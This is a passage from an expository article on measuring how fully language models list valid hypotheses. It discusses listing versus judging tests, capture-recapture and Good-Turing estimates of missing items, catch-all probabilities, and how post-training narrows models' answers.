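A model may also recognise a hypothesis as valid and still leave it off a list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, using rules so simple that ignorance was unlikely to explain a failure. Each of the 240 items had 15 English words and one rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In the judging test, the model saw one word at a time and answered yes or no to whether it fitted the rule. In the listing test, it had to list every word that fitted.

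They scored the lists with set F1, which combines coverage and precision:

set F1 = 2 × correct items listed ÷ (items listed + items in the valid set)

If five words fit the rule and a model lists four words, three of which fit, its coverage is 60 percent, its precision is 75 percent, and its set F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5) ≈ 0.67. A perfect list scores 1. The judging score is also an F1, calculated from the yes-or-no answers.

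The main comparison used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team repeated the comparison with lists of whole numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime".

| Model size | Words: judging | Words: listing | Numbers: judging | Numbers: listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 7B | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
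| 14B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 72B | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The 72B model judged every number correctly but still produced faulty lists. Larger models listed better but were still worse at listing than at judging. This gap depends on the model family. On the word lists, it was 0.13 and 0.19 for two Llama models and 0.04 for Mistral 7B.

Listing is harder because it involves more kinds of decision. A judging question puts one word in front of the model and asks for one answer. A list emerges item by item, and its probability is a product:

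P(list) = P(first item) × P(second item | first) × … × P(stop | all the items so far)

At each step the model must choose the next item or stop. It never answers a separate question about a word it passes over, and any word not on the list when it stops is omitted.

A further test supports this explanation, at least for the largest model. Chen, Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no beside each of the 15 words in a single reply, so the model did not have to choose which words to list or when to stop. The 72B model's set F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.71, almost equal to the 0.72 it reached when they asked about each word separately and scored the accepted words as a list. The 7B model rose only from 0.41 to 0.47, compared with 0.65 for separate questions, so it also had trouble making 15 decisions in one reply. The smallest model had a more basic problem, because 42 percent of what it wrote in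 one version of the listing test was not on the list it was given.

A low set F1 can result from wrong inclusions as well as omissions. The paper calls omission the dominant error, but in one comparison the 7B model listed an average of 5.5 words when the valid set averaged 4.9. A list longer than the valid set must contain more wrong items than it omits, so wrong inclusions outnumbered omissions in that comparison. The paper also tested whether models notice omissions planted in a finished list, which is a separate skill.

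The models had no difficulty with the rules. When the team asked each model for a short program that accepts the right words and ran it on the same lists, the programs from the 3B, 7B and 14B models scored 0.999, 0.978 and 0.999. The prompt contained the rule, so the models only had to restate it as code, not work it out from examples.

Test-time reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had a similar effect. Without it, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging words and 0.67 for listing them, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 for judging and 0.88 for listing. With it, on 120 of the items, GPT-5.1 scored 0.98 for both, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly 1 for judging and 0.96 for listing. Reasoning probably helps because the model can use those steps to apply the rule to each word before it commits to a list.

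Reasoning helped less reliably when no short rule defined the valid set. In another experiment, models wrote tests meant to accept every correct program for a task and reject the faulty ones. Qwen2.5 72B's tests accepted only 42 percent of the correct programs, though it judged individual programs well, with an F1 of 0.90. Many of the 14B model's tests required behaviour that the task description never mentioned. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning cut the gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8. It did not measurably help GPT-5.1, whose gap went from 0.31 to 0.44, a change small enough to be due to chance.

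### When two hypotheses count as one

Each of these scores depends on a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. HypoSpace treats two causal diagrams as the same only if they have the same arrows. In the puzzle with three services, an engineer might care only about which services fail when each one stops. Then A→B→C is the same hypothesis with or without the direct arrow from A to C, and the five diagrams reduce to three. A manager who wants to know only whether C fails when B fails has two hypotheses, yes and no.

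The model gets one proposal for each hypothesis in the valid set, so the rule also changes how many proposals it gets. The scores in the table are based on the same proposals as before, in the same order, up to the new limit.

| Two diagrams are the same if they have… | Valid set | Validity | Uniqueness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same arrows | 5 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| the same failures when each service stops | 3 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
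| the same answer on whether C fails when B fails | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of these rules is correct for every purpose. If the engineer is considering a backup for B, the direct arrow matters because the backup would keep C running when A fails only if that arrow is absent. The best rule merges hypotheses exactly when they lead to the same action.

The choice of which rules count as different has a large effect on HypoSpace's genetic scores. The benchmark treats "mother AND father" and "father AND mother" as one rule, but counts "NOT (NOT mother OR NOT father)" as another, even though it gives the same answer for every pair of parents. Each parent either has the trait or lacks it, so there are four possible pairs. The puzzle with 40 valid rules reveals the outcome for one pair, which leaves only eight possible combinations of outcomes (2 × 2 × 2) for the other three. At least 32 of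 the 40 rules must therefore make the same predictions as another rule on the list.

Chen, Lin and colleagues count them separately because they represent different mechanisms, which is reasonable if a biologist wants to know how the genes interact. For someone who only needs to predict the offspring, GPT-4o's nine rules might cover all eight possibilities or only a few of them, and its score of 9 out of 40 does not settle which. The same doubt applies to the finding that, on the hard genetic puzzles, no model recovered a rule with four or five logical operators. Some of those rules are probably long-winded versions of simpler ones. (Asking for a fixed number of operators did draw out a few.)

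Other benchmarks merge more solutions. *Best-of-Depth* (2026) includes puzzles that require neighbouring points in a network to have different colours, and it counts colourings that differ only in the names of the colours as one solution. Three points that are all connected to each other can take three colours in six ways, which this rule reduces to one. A model that found a single colouring would have coverage of 17 percent without the rule and 100 percent with it. When hypotheses contain numbers, the scorer also needs a margin of error. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which tests how well AI systems discover several hypotheses in a dataset, allows a 10 percent tolerance on the size of an effect. A tighter margin would make the same output look less complete.

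### From puzzles to briefings

No short rule that a program could run generates the causes of a database outage, so a briefing is closer to the programming tests, where reasoning gave mixed results, than to the word lists, where it nearly closed the gap. The word lists also gave the model every candidate in advance. An engineer who asks whether an expired certificate could explain the outage will probably get a good answer, but has to think of the certificate first. If a team keeps a checklist of known causes, the labelling result suggests asking the model for a yes or no on each one instead of an open-ended list, though the experiment did not involve briefings.

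HypoSpace's test of validity is also simpler than real evidence allows, because its observations contain no errors and a hypothesis either fits them or does not. In the yeast case, the researchers had to reduce measured growth to "alive" or "dead" before they could list the valid rules. Evidence about an outage more often makes a cause less likely without ruling it out, so someone has to decide how unlikely a cause can be and still belong in the valid set.

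An evaluator could replace the computed valid set with a list written by experts, but any gap in that list distorts the scores. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* includes such a test, which asked models for every word with a given meaning and scored their answers against WordNet, a large dictionary database. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", WordNet accepts "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The 14B model's answers included "master", "prototype" and "template", which all counted as wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore treat precision on this test as a lower bound.

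HypoSpace gives every valid hypothesis equal weight, which suits a puzzle but not a decision. One alternative is to weight each hypothesis by the expected loss from omitting it. In the outage, that loss was 10 minutes for the expired certificate and 3 minutes for the nightly backup. If these were the only two valid hypotheses, a list with just one of them would have 50 percent coverage under equal weighting. Weighted by expected loss, a list with only the certificate would score 77 percent and a list with only the backup 23 percent. This calculation still requires a complete list of valid hypotheses.

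*Before the Action* (2026) doesn't need a complete list of valid hypotheses because it compares sets of hypotheses with each other. Each case has a reference set, but it is entered anonymously alongside the other sets because it may lack a well-founded hypothesis. Graders use a rubric that covers, among other things, how broad each set is and whether its hypotheses point in different directions. This is closer to how a manager would compare two briefings, and it doesn't penalise a good idea for being unexpected. But if no set contains a particular hypothesis and no grader thinks of it, its absence won't lower any set's score.

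## Estimating what is missing when the full set is unknown

When nobody knows the full set of valid hypotheses, as in a real outage, an evaluator can use the best available list instead, estimate the size of the set from the overlap between independent lists, or leave the set open and assign a probability to "something else".

### Lists pooled from many systems

Search engineers faced this problem decades ago. To measure how many of the relevant documents a search engine finds, they would need to know every relevant document in the collection, but nobody can read a million articles for each query. Their usual solution is pooling, which Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) examine in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*. The organisers of a test gather the top results from many systems, ask people to judge the relevance of everything in that pool, and treat all other documents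 as irrelevant.

Pooling works only if the systems differ enough. In 2005, TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, built a pool from 50 sets of results for 50 queries. One system, which had drawn its search terms from relevant documents in an older collection, put 2,750 documents into the pool. About 405 of these were relevant documents that no other system had contributed. Without that system, they would have counted as irrelevant, and its own score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202. Buckley and colleagues found that the other systems had ranked documents containing the words of the query's title highest, and in a large collection there were enough such documents to fill the pool. The standard check for bias removes each system's unique finds and measures how much its score changes. If all the systems are alike, they have few unique finds, so the check doesn't detect the bias.

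Evaluators of AI-written answers now pool facts as well as documents. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which an assessor lists "nuggets", short facts that a good answer might contain, and marks the essential ones as vital. The assessor then checks each answer for every nugget. In the automated version, GPT-4o builds a list of at most 30 nuggets from documents relevant to the question.

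In one example, an AI system answered a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Of four vital nuggets (facts the answer should contain) in a sample from an automatically generated list, the answer fully contained two, partly contained one, and omitted the fact that rulers waged wars to capture slaves. In a list that people had edited, the closest nugget, about selling war captives, was only "okay", meaning useful but not essential. How serious the omission seemed therefore depended on which list was used. Automatic and human lists produced similar rankings of whole systems but agreed less well on individual questions.

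A hypothesis that appears in none of the pooled documents cannot become a nugget. Using language models to draft the nugget lists may narrow them further. For the 2025 evaluation, two GPT-4.1 models split each request into at most ten sub-questions, which people then reviewed (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). If the system under test is also a language model, it may produce the same items as the model that drafted the list. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted some official nuggets without any tuning to imitate them, even though human judges had written those nuggets. The paper predicts more overlap as models draft more of the lists. A high coverage score could then mean only that similar models wrote the list and the answer.

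The problem is clearest when the list comes from a single source. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a security company, compares AI code reviews with the flaws the company's own scanner found. The scanner scores 100 percent because its findings are the list. Claude Opus 4.6 matched every listed flaw in some categories and none in others. Finding a real flaw the scanner had missed could not raise its coverage.

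One remedy is to treat every list as a draft. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to flag any item that looks like one member of a larger category, then search for the other members without relying on the draft. This works well for finding other members of a known item's category, but it would lead from "faulty release" to "expired certificate" only if somebody had already thought of a category that contains both.

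### Estimating the total from an overlap

Capture-recapture estimates how many items everyone has missed. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, then catch a second group and count how many have tags. If most of the second group have tags, the population is probably small.

Suppose two reviewers separately list possible causes of the outage. One lists 12 and the other lists 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 causes, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the causes, then the 10 on the second list are half of the total, which must be 20:

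estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ items on both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different causes, so the estimate implies that four are missing, but it does not show which ones. The estimate is also imprecise. A common correction for small numbers gives a total of 19.4 with a standard error of about 3, so a rough 95 percent range runs from the 16 causes already seen to about 25.

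If the reviewers had 9 causes in common, the estimate would fall to 13.3. They would have found 13 between them, so the list would look complete. It might be, but two reviewers who learned from the same handbook would also overlap heavily, and both would miss whatever the handbook omits.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, that a reviewer is equally likely to find any cause, and that somebody can tell when two entries describe the same cause. The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on which assumption fails.

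| What goes wrong | Effect on the overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers share training or sources | Too large | Too low |
| Some causes are much more obvious than others | Too large | Too low |
| The reviewers divide the work between them | Too small | Too high |
| One cause appears under two names | Too small | Too high |

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an example of the last two problems. An earlier study had extracted citations in two ways, by label and by name. Only 21.4 percent of the citations by label also turned up by name, partly because an author needs only one of the two. Name matching also produced false links, and both problems inflated the estimate. Ecologists' estimates are inflated in a similar way when an error in a genetic test creates a "ghost" animal that nobody can recapture.

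If reviewers list hypotheses that the evidence rules out, the formula estimates how many hypotheses such reviewers might list, valid or not. Somebody has to remove the invalid ones before applying the formula.

### Tests of capture-recapture

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture most thoroughly, because they need to know how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. Eick and colleagues introduced it to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Eick's team had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said they did, but inspectors are poor judges of how many defects they have overlooked.

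Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) ran a stricter test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects, some of them omissions. Six to eight professionals at a NASA centre had inspected each document. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors, applied six estimators to each team's findings, and compared the estimates with the true number of defects.

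The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was satisfactory. The best one for teams of three had a median error of −27 percent, so it would typically estimate about 15 defects in a document that had 20. Other estimators were less biased but occasionally failed badly, and one estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number. With four or more inspectors, the best estimators were those that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimation in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* and propose a correction based on past experience.

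An older variant uses planted defects. Suppose an editor removes 10 known causes from a briefing, and a reviewer notices 8 of them along with 12 genuine omissions. If the reviewer also catches 80 percent of genuine omissions, there are 15 in total, and three remain unnoticed. Mills proposed this approach for software in 1972. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes the estimate of what remains too low. The same objection applies to planted omissions.

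In systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a question, researchers use the overlap between databases to estimate how many articles they have missed. Kastner, Straus and colleagues proposed in 2009 that searchers could stop once this estimate was small enough. But the method assumes that databases are independent, and they are not, because a prominent journal is likely to be in all of them and an obscure one in none. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) applies the method to something closer to hypotheses, using overlapping networks of causes and effects to estimate how many causal links exist.

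Researchers have also begun to use the method on language models. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) adapted it to score generated text. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used it to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, based on two activity logs, which lost entries when their software crashed, and a record of the system's final state. The 95 percent interval contained the true number, taken from an independent ledger, in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs excluded for technical faults count as failures.

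Without the end-state record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Two logs that lose the same entries can't be used to estimate how many both lost, but the end-state record has different gaps. For a list of causes, an equivalent might be comparing a model's suggestions with the company's repair records rather than with another model's.

Theodoro's simulations also show that failures can go unnoticed. When the logs lost entries 20 percent more often for actions that the end-state record could not capture, the interval contained the true value in only 19 percent of trials, yet it was barely wider than before. Theodoro cites two other applications to language models, one that estimates how complete a security audit is and one that counts labelling errors from the verdicts of several AI judges. In the second, the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a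 simple count.

### When models miss the same things

If two language models replace the two reviewers, independence becomes much harder to defend. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli gave nine models from seven families the same questions and measured how closely their errors coincided. The number of independent votes in a panel of k models is approximately

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

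The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391 on the main task, so the panel had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. In another task, the models chose which of two hypotheses better explained some observations. The panel had about 2.5 independent votes on this task, and its majority was right 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 91.2 percent for the best single model.

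Better models do not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often pairs of models both accept a false claim. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the rate of shared false acceptance only went from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose slightly. The formula they use for shared errors also works for shared omissions. If two models miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the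 valid hypotheses, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose there are 100 valid hypotheses and each model finds 60. The table applies the study's two correlations to this invented case. The correlations come from judgements of true and false claims, so the table only illustrates how a moderate correlation would affect a capture-recapture estimate.

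| Correlation | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.26 | 42.2 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 7.5 | 22.2 |
| 0.36 | 44.6 | 75.4 | 80.6 | 5.3 | 24.6 |

As the correlation rises, more hypotheses are missing, but the estimate of how many are missing falls. At a correlation of 0.36, an evaluator would conclude that the models had found 93 percent of the valid hypotheses when they had found 75 percent.

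Gorbett and colleagues can detect some errors that two models share, without an answer key, by looking for cases where both models accept a statement and its opposite. This method can't detect a hypothesis that two lists both omit, because the omission produces no such contradiction.

Asking several models can still be worthwhile if the evaluator combines their lists instead of taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. But for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. That figure overstates the models' combined knowledge, because with 15 models and a few answer options, at least one will often guess correctly. Still, a combined list keeps a hypothesis that only one model proposes, which a majority vote would discard.

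### Sampling one model many times

An evaluator with only one model can ask it the same question repeatedly and look at the rare answers. Suppose the engineer asks a model 20 times, in separate conversations, for one possible cause of the outage:

| Cause | Times proposed |
|---|---|
| Faulty release | 8 |
| Too many connections | 5 |
| Failing disk | 2 |
| Changed firewall rule | 2 |
| Wrong server clock | 1 |
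| Cut cable | 1 |
| Nightly backup | 1 |

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next answer will be new as the share of samples that contain an answer seen only once. Three causes appeared only once in the 20 samples, so the estimate is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15. An answer seen once could easily have been missed, so a large number of such answers suggests that others just as rare were missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the idea to studies of animal species by Fisher, Corbet and Williams, and to later work by Good.

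Twenty samples are too few for a useful guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error of the Good-Turing estimate. At 95 percent confidence and 20 samples, the bound is about 1.18, which is uninformative because a probability estimate cannot be off by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 2,600 samples. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error will often be smaller, but 0.15 is still only a rough estimate.

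Good-Turing gives the probability of a new answer but not the number of answers still to come. For that, an evaluator can use Chao1. If f₁ is the number of answers seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then

estimated total = answers seen + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 7 + 9 ÷ 4 = 9.25

If nothing appears exactly twice, the documentation of the *chao1* software replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ 2.

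The formula is easiest to understand when all S possible answers are equally likely. If each appears λ times on average, the expected numbers of answers seen zero, one and two times are approximately Se^(−λ), Sλe^(−λ) and Sλ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives Se^(−λ), the expected number unseen. When some answers are rarer than others, the true number unseen is at least as large as the formula's result. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) derives this inequality for a version that counts how many samples contain each species. That version suits an evaluator who asks for a whole list each time.

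Chao1 therefore estimates the minimum number of species. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, points out that this makes the coverage a maximum, so a value of 0.5 means that researchers have seen at most half of the species. In the outage example, the engineer has seen at most about 76 percent (7 ÷ 9.25) of the model's possible answers. This figure also depends on which answers count as the same, as the puzzle scores do.

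These numbers estimate what this model would still propose if someone kept asking, not how many causes the outage could have. If the model never proposes an expired certificate, the Good-Turing estimate will be close to zero after a million samples, even though that possible cause is still missing.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) shows how wide the gap can be between what a model could name and what exists. The researchers asked models thousands of times to name human diseases, kept the names that appear in a medical catalogue of 11,872 diseases, and used a refined version of Good-Turing to estimate how many more each model could name. GPT-4o named 589 diseases out of an estimated 1,096 it could name. Those 589 were 54 percent of the estimated total but only 5 percent of the catalogue. Qwen2.5-7B named 763 diseases and its estimated total was also 763,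 so an evaluator without the catalogue would have concluded that its list was complete.

The method is more useful for deciding whether to keep asking. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that counting the distinct meanings in a small sample understates how many a model could give, and it uses Good-Turing to correct the count. *SENECA* (2026) develops a related estimator for small samples and tests it on samples of 10 to 50 insects. If the estimated chance of a new answer is 40 percent, a few more requests will probably add to the list. If it is near zero, the engineer needs a different prompt, another source or a person, because models do not sample ideas as people do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared models' research ideas with 11,683 human ideas based on the same literature and found that every model's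 mix of idea types was far from the human mix.

### A probability for "something else"

A writer who cannot count the missing hypotheses can still reserve some probability for them. Philosophers of science have debated how to do this for more than fifty years, because Bayes' rule requires probabilities that add up to 1 across all possible theories, and nobody has thought of all of them.

Abner Shimony, in *Scientific Inference* (1970), wanted every seriously proposed hypothesis to start with enough probability that evidence could later favour it. The catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the named ones is true, is not a definite proposal, and Shimony's approach avoids giving it a probability. Scientists can instead calculate probabilities by assuming that one of the named hypotheses is true. Wesley Salmon (1990) explained that the missing number is hard to supply because saying how well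 unlisted theories predict the evidence would require foreseeing the future of science. He recommended comparing named theories with each other, which cancels out the catch-all, but an engineer can't tell from such a comparison that all the named causes are probably wrong.

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman objected to the rule that a new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, the share reserved for theories nobody has proposed yet. He argued that the catch-all would shrink with every new theory, until later ones started with too little probability to have a fair chance. If it begins at 5 percent and each new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth receives 0.16 percent. Earman thought that a new theory can instead lead scientists to reassess all their probabilities, a change that Bayes' rule does not govern.

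Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep the catch-all but give it a set of possible probabilities instead of a single value. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, they split the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. Evidence that people already had can then support the new hypothesis.

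In the outage briefing with a catch-all, "something else" started at 5 percent. After reading the log line, the engineer thinks of an expired certificate and splits the 5 percent into 2 percent for that cause and 3 percent for everything still unlisted. The line's chance of appearing is still 90 percent if the certificate has expired and 0.1 percent under each listed cause. Its chance under the remaining catch-all is unknown, so the engineer tries every value from 0 to 100 percent and finds that the probability of an expired certificate lies between 37 and 95 percent. Across that whole range, an expired certificate is about 27 times as likely as the faulty release, which is enough to decide what to check first.

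The right size for the catch-all depends partly on how often people fail to think of the true hypothesis. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued that scientists regularly fail in this way. They often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. His main cases are the nineteenth-century theories of heredity by Darwin, Galton and Weismann. Each man failed to consider alternatives that emerged later, though the evidence of the time supported them equally well. Stanford concluded that scientists today are probably also missing equally well-supported alternatives to their fundamental theories.

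Critics question whether past science is a fair guide to current science. Michael Devitt argued that scientific methods have improved, so earlier failures are weaker evidence about current theories. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that most scientific work is recent, and that the best theories have been stable during that time. Anjan Chakravartty argued that an unconceived alternative may preserve the parts of a theory that matter most. Stanford has replied that peer review and modern research funding may make scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives. Both sides can accept the historical cases and still disagree about the size of the catch-all today.

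A failed search for alternatives to a theory can also be evidence for it. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, 2015) proves that such a failure raises the theory's probability under certain conditions. We must be unsure how many alternatives exist, and a larger number must make it less likely both that the search fails and that the theory is right. The difficulty of the problem must also not depend on that number.

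Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a list contains the true cause. A reviewer then looks for other causes and finds none. If the reviewer would miss an unlisted true cause only 20 percent of the time, the probability that the list contains the true cause rises to 83 percent. If the reviewer would miss it 90 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 53 percent. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger recognise that a failed search may show only that the problem is hard. If ten models tend to miss the same causes, their finding nothing is much weaker evidence than ten independent reviewers finding nothing.

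### Setting the number from past surprises

For events that recur, past cases can provide a starting probability for the catch-all, "something else". This also helps correct intuition, since people tend to underestimate "all other causes". Suppose a company has 40 past outages with confirmed causes, and in 6 of them the true cause was missing from the first briefing. That suggests a 15 percent probability for "something else", with a 95 percent range of about 7 to 29 percent.

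The company can also apply Good-Turing to its outage records. If 8 of the 40 outages had a cause that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next outage will have a cause never recorded before is 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percent. Because the samples are real failures, this estimate describes actual outages rather than a model's output. It still assumes that future outages will resemble past ones, which may be false after the company replaces its database.

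The records may also understate surprises. If the team never found the cause of another 4 outages, those are the most likely to have had an unlisted cause. Counting them all as surprises would raise the rate from 15 to 23 percent. But engineers who add each surprise to a checklist should miss fewer causes in future. The team must also decide which outages to count, because the rate for all outages may differ from the rate for those that follow a release. A similar choice divides Stanford and the critics, who have far fewer comparable cases to draw on. A one-off event may have no suitable record.

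Even with a good starting probability, the team still needs to estimate how likely the new evidence would be under an unlisted cause. They could check how often a security error appeared in the logs of the 6 surprising outages. If it appeared in one, the rate is 17 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. This uncertainty hardly matters for the log line about the certificate, because the line is so unlikely under the listed causes that the probability of "something else" would rise from 15 percent to between 84 and 99 percent. If the line had a 5 percent chance under each listed cause, the probability of "something else" could be anywhere from 10 to 66 percent, and the engineer could not tell whether to keep investigating the release or look for a new cause.

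## Why models repeat the likeliest hypotheses, and whether training can change that

Asking a model the same question again and again seldom produces a complete list. Chen, Lin and colleagues, who built the HypoSpace puzzles, explain why with a short calculation. Suppose a model proposes one valid hypothesis at a time, and each draw is independent of the others. If it proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h), the chance that h never appears in N draws is (1 − p(h))^N, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p(h))^N. Adding up those chances gives the average number of different hypotheses that N draws will produce:

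expected distinct hypotheses = sum over all h of [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

Now suppose that the model has K favourites, with a combined probability of α. The favourites can add at most K to the total. Any other hypothesis has at most an N × p(h) chance of appearing, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The other hypotheses have a combined probability of 1 − α, so together they add at most N(1 − α):

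expected distinct hypotheses ≤ K + N(1 − α)

If there are 100 valid hypotheses and 5 of them hold 99 percent of the probability, 100 draws will produce at most 5 + 100 × 0.01 = 6 different ones on average. Every proposal is valid, but on average they cover at most 6 percent of the valid hypotheses. The table compares this with a model that gives all 100 hypotheses equal probability. The third column assumes that the 5 most likely hypotheses share their 99 percent equally and the other 95 share the remaining 1 percent equally.

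| Draws | Upper bound | Expected number with 5 favourites | Expected number with no favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6.0 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 14.5 | 100.0 |
| 10,000 | 105 (uninformative) | 66.8 | 100.0 |

When a model favours some hypotheses, it takes about 6,600 draws before any particular one of the other 95 has an even chance of having appeared. If a hypothesis has zero probability under a prompt, no number of draws will produce it.

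The paper's conclusion calls this collapse in coverage inevitable, but the argument holds only for independent draws from a model that gives a few hypotheses most of the probability. It therefore applies better to an engineer asking about an outage in 20 separate conversations than to the HypoSpace tests, where the model had access to its earlier proposals and could avoid them.

Making sampling more random did not solve the problem in the HypoSpace tests. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Low values favour the most likely next word, and a value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, coverage on the hard genetic puzzles rose from 8.6 to 10.5 percent for GPT-4o, from 23.0 to 24.9 percent for Claude Opus 4, and from 46.0 to 50.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These changes are small compared with the variation between puzzles.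 But the test stopped at 1, so it never raised the chance of unlikely answers above the models' original probabilities.

### How training narrows the answers

Researchers call a model's tendency to return the same few likely answers mode collapse. Part of it comes from post-training, the stage in which developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to give helpful answers. They often do this with preference data, which are people's ratings of different answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar-sounding text, and they model the rating as

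reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

The parameter α measures the preference for typical text, with zero meaning no preference. The estimates come from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public dataset. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality.

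Developers usually train a model to maximise the reward minus a penalty, β, for moving away from the base model. Under this formula, the best possible result is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

When several answers are equally good, only the first factor differs between them. Its exponent is greater than 1, so likely answers become likelier and unlikely ones nearly disappear. Suppose a base model names four causes of the outage with the probabilities in the second column, and raters consider all four equally good.

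| Cause | Base model | Exponent of 2 | Exponent of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 70% | 91.3% | 97.6% |
| Too many connections | 20% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Failing disk | 8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Expired certificate | 2% | 0.07% | 0.002% |

An engineer who asks the base model 20 times has a 33 percent chance of seeing the certificate at least once. With an exponent of 2, the chance is 1.5 percent.

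The estimate of α may overstate the bias, because the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer. Preference data are also not the only cause of collapse. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. Diversity fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after training on example answers, then to 10.8 percent after training on preferences, so the larger drop came before the preference data were used. Training on examples does not always narrow a model's answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained this way can also end up too diverse, depending on the model and the data.

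Reinforcement learning can further narrow the range of answers a model gives. In its simplest form, the model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and the model scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose that 60 percent of such patients have appendicitis and 40 percent have a stone. A model that always answers "appendicitis" scores 0.6 on average. A model that answers "appendicitis" 60 percent of the time and "kidney stone" 40 percent of the time scores only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore favours the first model, which misses every kidney stone.

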